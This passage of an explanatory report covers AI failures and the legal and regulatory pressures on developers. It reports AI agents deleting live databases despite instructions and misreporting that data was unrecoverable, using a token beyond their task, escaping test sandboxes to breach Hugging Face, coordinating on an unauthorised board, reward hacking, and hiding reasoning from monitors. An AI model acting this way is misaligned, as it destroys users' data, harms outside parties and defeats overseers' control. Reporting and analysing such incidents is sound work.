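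City officials knew a chatbot could mislead the public. At a panel that same month, the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. He said a government must not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Someone who knew the law could have found the problem before launch by asking the chatbot a few basic questions about tips, cash and vouchers.

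After the reporters published their findings, Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it. The city's technology office defended the chatbot as a clearly marked pilot that had already given thousands of people accurate answers, in a statement to Engadget reported in *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). The city added a more prominent warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

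The city could have limited the chatbot to questions that staff had checked, or replaced it with links to the existing official pages. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict some topics, but in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. Nobody had adequately tested for the failure at first, but by then officials knew about it and still left the chatbot in use.

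The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. It told auditors that it had no information about business rubbish disposal, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The city claimed more than 95% accuracy, but its calculation left out some questions. The auditors counted every question and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Even that range did not account for answers the city had marked as having "room for improvement".

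The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same complaints. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively:

share of ratings that were negative = 50 / 70 = 71%

share of all questions with a negative rating = 50 / 2,200 = 2.3%

The auditors stressed the first figure, and the city relied on one close to the second. Neither figure is an error rate, since a shopkeeper who receives a confident wrong answer about tips has no reason to complain. To find the error rate, officials would have had to check a random sample of answers, as with Michigan's fraud findings. When the auditors asked the city for evidence of its testing, it gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

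It is unclear whether anyone acted on the illegal advice, so the documented loss is mainly public money. Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city took it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the reporters first showed that it was giving illegal advice.

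## What harm has followed when AI agents act on their own?

A shopkeeper who got illegal advice from New York's chatbot could still check it before taking workers' tips. An AI agent may leave no time for such a check, because it uses software tools to issue refunds, send emails or delete files itself. Its mistakes have usually taken effect before anyone sees them.

The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. Suppose a hotel uses an agent to tidy its computer records, and once in 1,000 jobs the agent deletes the wrong folder. If the agent can reach only a practice copy, an employee copies the folder back. If it can reach the live system, the hotel loses its bookings until someone restores them from a backup. If it can reach the backups too, the bookings may be gone for good. The reliability scores described earlier would be the same in all three cases, because the agent makes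 the mistake equally often.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

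The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that would restore an earlier version of the application, including its database. Lemkin tried it and got his data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. The entry on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still has "Loss of Production Data" in its title.

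The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still alter live data. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The company then separated databases and made rollbacks safer (Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*). Vanlightly also describes a Google coding agent deleting a user's files around the same time, so the problem was not limited to Replit.

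The second case, in April 2026, was worse because the backups were deleted too. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, blamed an agent made by the coding company Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. While doing a routine job in a test environment, it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That volume held the live database and its backups.

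| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during the freeze | Run no destructive command unless asked |
| Permission | Alter the live database | Delete live storage, through an access token with broad powers |
| Missing safeguard | A technical block on changes to live data | A confirmation step, and backups stored elsewhere |
| Recovery | The user rolled the database back | Railway helped restore the data |

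Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A single command to Railway could wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, although Railway was promoting coding agents to its customers. PocketOS shares some responsibility. The agent used a token it had found, and the company had not realised how much access the token gave, according to TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026).

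PocketOS took 30 hours to get running again after the nine-second deletion (ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Staff began rebuilding records by hand. After Crane's account spread widely online, Railway's chief executive stepped in and helped restore data within an hour. A small company whose complaint attracted less attention might have waited longer.

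Both failures were knowable by the standard set out earlier. Engineers have long kept test systems apart from live ones and stored backups separately, because people also delete the wrong thing. Lemkin's case had also been public for nine months by April 2026. The evidence for both deletions comes mainly from the customers, but the data loss and recovery seem undisputed.

### Why a written instruction is not enough

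To a language model, an instruction is more text to take into account. The model usually follows it, but other text, such as an error message or the wording of the task, can outweigh it. Suppose an agent obeys "never delete live data" 99.9% of the times it matters, and it matters 2,000 times a year:

chance of at least one forbidden deletion = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If the agent's account isn't allowed to delete live data, the database rejects a delete command regardless of why the model issued it. Using a model that follows instructions more reliably makes a deletion less likely, but narrower permissions limit the damage when the model fails to follow them. A delay before deletion also gives someone time to cancel it.

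Such limits make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that cannot delete anything cannot clear out old files. Limits also take work to set, because someone has to decide in advance which permissions each job needs. A company that skips this work gets a more capable assistant on the first day, which may be why so many people skip it. Technical limits can also have flaws that a capable enough agent may find.

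### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the non-profit that later inspected Anthropic, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model drove most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The failure arose in testing rather than in a product, but it affected outsiders.

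Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers but had wrongly inferred that a further check would disqualify them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

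### Precautions OpenAI did not take

The test environments were less isolated than OpenAI intended because they shared an internal service for installing software, which had its own internet connection. OpenAI had tested this setup, and the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time, which partly excuses the company. But OpenAI was measuring how well models can break into computers, so it had particular reason to expect attempts on its own computers.

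OpenAI had also left off the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it did this intentionally, to measure the models' full hacking ability. This was a fair reason to turn off refusals, since a model that declines to hack reveals little about how well it can, but a poor reason not to monitor the models. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the test. The company later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

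Staff had several earlier chances to step in, according to OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
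| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents | Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before the company whose agents were carrying it out did, and by 19 July had already stopped it and announced it publicly.

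OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". This admission supports two of the four forms of neglect, since OpenAI left off safeguards it already had and failed to monitor the test adequately. It is less clear whether OpenAI also went ahead despite a known failure. Some employees had seen agents communicate and reach the internet, but this doesn't show they knew that agents would attack another company. The information also didn't reach everyone who needed it. System-theoretic process analysis is meant to reveal such gaps between teams.

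Training may have made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run, and some received rewards after doing so. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got a high score. The score was a proxy, like the thumbs-up ratings used to train GPT-4o.

### Who was affected

Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face acknowledged in a statement, quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), that the agents also opened five customer datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported finding no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public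 models or datasets, which many other companies build on.

The agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used four accounts on four outside services. Within OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to part of its research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

These facts come from the two companies' own investigations, and some details changed during that work. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face corrected the reported length of the attack, its description of the datasets and an early claim about answer keys. The unauthorised access is well established, and Hugging Face had to spend staff time investigating and containing it. There is much less evidence of lasting loss to its customers.

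### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about its safety practices (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

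OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic and Meta have indeed said that their models hacked real systems during tests. But a failure that several laboratories share is easier to foresee, which weakens OpenAI's reply.

OpenAI has admitted many of the facts about the break-in. The open questions are whether its conduct broke the law and whether its public statements were misleading. The missed warnings strengthen the state's case on foreseeability, though no court has ruled. The difference between 80 and 27 would be damaging to OpenAI if the undisclosed incidents were serious, but much less so if they were brief and harmless.

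California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. Even 1,000 proven violations would cost them only $5 million in total. The court orders the state seeks could matter far more, because they would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations.

### Tens of thousands of incidents, few known injuries

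In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes internal tests as well as real use, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most incidents caused no known harm in the outside world.

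The total is less surprising given how many tests the companies run. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Ordinary work would presumably produce far fewer attempts per run, so the total is weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves for a customer.

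Some incidents affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Other incidents came close. From 26 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In many of these, the agents tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code, according to the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page. The institute reportedly detected and contained the actions, and nobody identified any harm.

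Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes these cases by how the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and the institute connected its agents on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American. This criticism seems too harsh on the institute if it caught the actions itself, but the criticism fits OpenAI's account of its test.

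Agents acting on their own have so far caused much less documented harm than simpler systems. Two companies lost databases and recovered data, one AI company suffered a serious intrusion, and some people's private images became public. None of this reportedly injured anyone, whereas Robodebt's arithmetic produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Most of the incidents Axios counted were near misses or less serious.

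That comparison reflects what people have so far allowed agents to do. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database would have caused far more suffering if it had held the same permissions over a hospital's records. The investigations were also still under way in September.

### What outsiders can find out

Someone choosing an agent can learn little about how its developer tested it. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed agents that academic researchers published in February 2026, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may have run tests they did not publish, and some had tested the underlying model, but tests of a model's answers would not reveal that an agent can delete a customer's backups.

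The public record also overrepresents companies that disclose incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, and METR believes most of the cases occurred during real use. Of the 24, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may be no worse than other companies' agents, since a company that publishes nothing contributes no cases.

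After an incident, even the victim may not be able to work out the cause. Lemkin and Crane each asked the agent to explain itself and published its apologetic replies, which newspapers called confessions. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what led to the command. TechYes warned readers to treat the agent's explanation in the PocketOS story with caution.

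Ezell and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describes what investigators need instead. For PocketOS, activity logs would show what the agent had read and done before it deleted the volume. System documentation and access to the system itself would show what instructions Cursor had added and whether the same model repeats the mistake. Information about the tools would show what the token allowed and whether Railway's software gave any warning. With all three, an investigator could tell whether the agent misread its surroundings or ignored correct information, two faults that a developer would need to fix differently.

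According to The Decoder, METR has asked for still more in serious cases. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For example, investigators could not have learned from transcripts of the July attack alone that earlier training had rewarded agents for tampering.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access at OpenAI, including about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they said they had disclosed any removal by OpenAI of material important to their conclusions. But they spent only six days there and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit excluded the company's handling of the incident and the agents' earlier escapes during training, so the evidence that OpenAI missed warnings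 in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

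## What has made developers deal with failure modes before release?

METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. Developers need a reason to look for failures earlier. Regulators can block a product's sale, laws can require companies to report failures, courts and consumer agencies can make companies pay, and companies can set their own release rules. All four pressures have changed what some developers do, but the evidence of new tests and documents is much better than the evidence of fewer injuries.

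### Approval before sale

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, usually have to run clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, named 510(k) after a section of American law. The maker picks an earlier product, called the predicate, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective, or raise different safety questions. For a program that finds tumours, the evidence is often a test on stored scans.

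Such a test can measure how many tumours the program finds, but not whether radiologists will notice its mistakes, whether it works with another hospital's scanners, or whether patients live longer. The predicate may also have reached the market through a comparison with an earlier program. Suppose one program finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept any successor that comes within two percentage points of the one before. After five generations, a program that finds only 80% could be on sale, although each successor passed its comparison. The FDA does not apply a fixed margin, and many new programs are better than their predicates, but a comparison with ordinary care, as in the Swedish screening trial, would reveal such a decline.

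The FDA can ask for more evidence when no suitable device is already on the market for comparison. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The maker first tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without. The company could not sell the product without authorisation, so this is good evidence that requiring it can change what a developer tests.

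Regulatory approval can only make developers deal with failure modes in products that require it. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance because vendors generally treated such software as advice to doctors, which a 2016 law partly exempts from FDA regulation. No regulator checked before release whether the model's warnings reached doctors before they had acted.

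Approval also takes time and money, and it can delay repairs because a major change to a device may need a new clearance. To reduce that delay, the FDA now lets makers of AI devices get planned updates approved in advance, along with the tests each update must pass.

### Duties to report

A company that has to report failures to a regulator can't count on nobody finding out, and the regulator can warn others. Three laws create such duties for AI:

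| Law | Who must report | What and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring, policing and emergency triage | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
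| California's SB 53 | Developers of "frontier" models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The National Law Review reported the European postponement in July 2026. Some European duties already apply, and the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

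According to TensorFeed's summary, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow their own framework.

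The laws also differ in what counts as reportable. The EU's Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. SB 53 is narrower and covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model files or from loss of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

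These duties would not cover most of the failures in earlier sections. A small vendor's triage tool is not a frontier model, and its European duties will not take effect for at least a year. New York's business chatbot gave illegal advice, but the city did not develop the model behind it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on one of the most capable models of its time, but nobody was hurt. SB 53 may not even have required a report about the Hugging Face break-in, because no one was injured and OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, though not against another company.

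Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power is the wrong test for agents, because the danger depends more on an agent's independence, setting and tools. They also note that developers can't observe incidents involving models that other people download and run themselves. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that spreads between devices and adapts its strategy as it goes. Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, not only the original developer. They add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

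The laws have changed what companies write down. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match SB 53 and the European code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers released models and some risks from models used inside the company. But OpenAI says its older, voluntary rules remain the foundation, so the laws may have changed its practices much less than they changed its documents. The July break-in happened less than two months after the framework was published.

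### Lawsuits and consumer protection

Someone harmed by a product can sue for negligence. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the earlier example, a $2 million fix would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so a company that left the fault in place would be negligent.

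The threat of a lawsuit pushes a company to fix a fault only if the company expects to pay. Many victims never learn that software was involved or can't afford a lawyer. If victims recover less than 40% of their losses, the company saves money by not fixing the fault, even if it loses every case that reaches court.

Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. A claimant might argue that a safer design was practical or that the warnings were inadequate. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A revised European directive expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses, which would make it riskier for a vendor to hide its test results. But the directive covers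 injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone a benefits office had falsely accused of fraud.

Lawsuits appear to have changed some products. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after families had sued. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the suits may not have been the only reason, and the change came after users had died. Approval before sale can weaken the pressure from lawsuits. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, full FDA approval has protected medical device makers from most injury claims under state law, though clearance through the 510(k) process generally has not.

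A consumer agency can act before anyone is hurt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for a claim likely to mislead customers about something important to them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed the tool was 53% accurate on general writing, and the company had to agree to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, alleging that the company had failed to test or monitor a system that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

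The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The demands, sent on 14 October, are each more than 50 pages long and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Most of these details come from one unnamed source, but the FTC has confirmed the investigation. The agency could use the documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. It has not announced any finding.

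Penalties for deception can make companies say less about their safeguards. A company that promises to stop a runaway agent within a minute may face a legal claim if it takes two, so promising nothing is legally safer. ZURB reports that a lawyer made a similar point to TechCrunch. It also reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five AI companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five, and Meta showed no evidence of having a plan.

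### Companies' own release rules

A developer can hold back a model without waiting for a regulator or a court. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* said the company would not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, it also required safeguards during development. But according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI's leaders could reject the advice of its internal safety group, and the company could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

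The rules faced a serious test in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| By 18 August | Paused some training of upcoming models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability |
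| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short of the company's safety standard |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company finding a failure and holding back the product. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent fix a difficult bug, but it is dangerous when the remaining obstacle is an access control. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

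OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these decisions required substantial engineering work and delayed research. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company that was only trying to look careful could have chosen less demanding measures.

However, the decisions were partly a response to pressure. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and politicians were demanding stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much each pressure mattered.

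Under the newer rules OpenAI set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that teams of OpenAI's models keep trying to break out of the research environment, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. There is some evidence of improvement, since monitors caught the model that reached the internet in September, whereas nobody had run OpenAI's monitoring software on the July test.

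OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent cannot destroy a customer's data. It might argue that the agent has no permission to delete live files and cannot reach the backups. The evidence would include the permission settings, the results of attempts to get around them, and a test of restoring the backups. A reviewer could then look for a gap, such as a forgotten access token like the one PocketOS's agent found. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such cases as an aspiration and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

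*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees at the two companies doubt that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers also fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Mills relied on anonymous sources, so readers can't judge how representative they are. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that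 executives sometimes do give up a release, but one delay does not show what they would do if they had no prospect of a safe version.

Rules about release also don't cover failures inside the company. The model that drove most of the July attack had never been released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it used "heavily" for its own work but had no plans to sell. Anthropic conceded in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI addresses this gap by reviewing models before employees use them. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which outside groups, including METR, assess the company's safeguards on site. Their findings could show whether the reviews work, but OpenAI still decides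 what happens when a model fails one.

### Delay, paperwork and large firms

Some opponents of stricter rules worry most about delay. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and should stay ahead. Delay can also lead to deaths, as in the sepsis example, where patients were better off with a faulty alert than with none. But developers can often restrict part of a product and release the rest. In September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while giving only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Delay is easier to justify when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

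Rules can also produce paperwork without improving safety. The start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that AI companies might "game" any benchmarks that regulators used, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A company could train a model on questions similar to the official test's and improve little else. Outside testers can make this harder by changing the questions and keeping them secret. Documents are more useful when a decision depends on them. For example, a list of known faults can prevent harm if a named manager has to accept each serious fault in writing before launch.

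Large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones. A required test that costs $5 million takes 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but half at one that earns $10 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* similarly predicts that the cost of monitoring will make it harder for new companies to build the most advanced models. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by putting its heaviest duties on large developers. But exempting small companies also exempts a small vendor whose triage tool misses heart attacks. Rules based on how dangerous the use is would cover that vendor, and hospitals could share the cost of testing by pooling past cases.

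### The aviation comparison

Airlines and aircraft makers face all four pressures, but they also have an established way to learn from failures across the industry, which AI developers mostly lack. In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes separately from the regulator, and courts can't use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. The regulator can then order every operator of an aircraft model to fix a fault. Pilots and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they usually avoid a penalty, which removes part of the incentive to stay silent.

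Investigators also have a shared way to classify causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, supervision, and the organisation. In Uber's Tempe crash, these would include the operator watching her phone, the dull, repetitive route, supervisors who rarely checked the video, and the lack of a safety division. An investigator who considered only the phone use would recommend a more attentive operator and leave the other causes unaddressed.

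US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Reporting contributed to this record, as did better aircraft and training. But the industry still catches some failures too late. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash.

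AI would be harder to oversee this way than aviation. A plane crash is obvious, but a patient may never learn that she was sent home because of a program. An aircraft type also changes slowly and has a defined job, while a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight and users can ask it anything. Investigators also can't always take a model's behaviour under inspection at face value, as they can an aircraft's. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors.

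The comparison with aviation fits driverless cars best, because they record their movements and the NTSB already investigates some of their crashes. It could also fit AI agents whose owners keep complete logs of what the agents read and did. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a flight recorder is often the record of a private conversation, so investigators would need rules for when they may read it.
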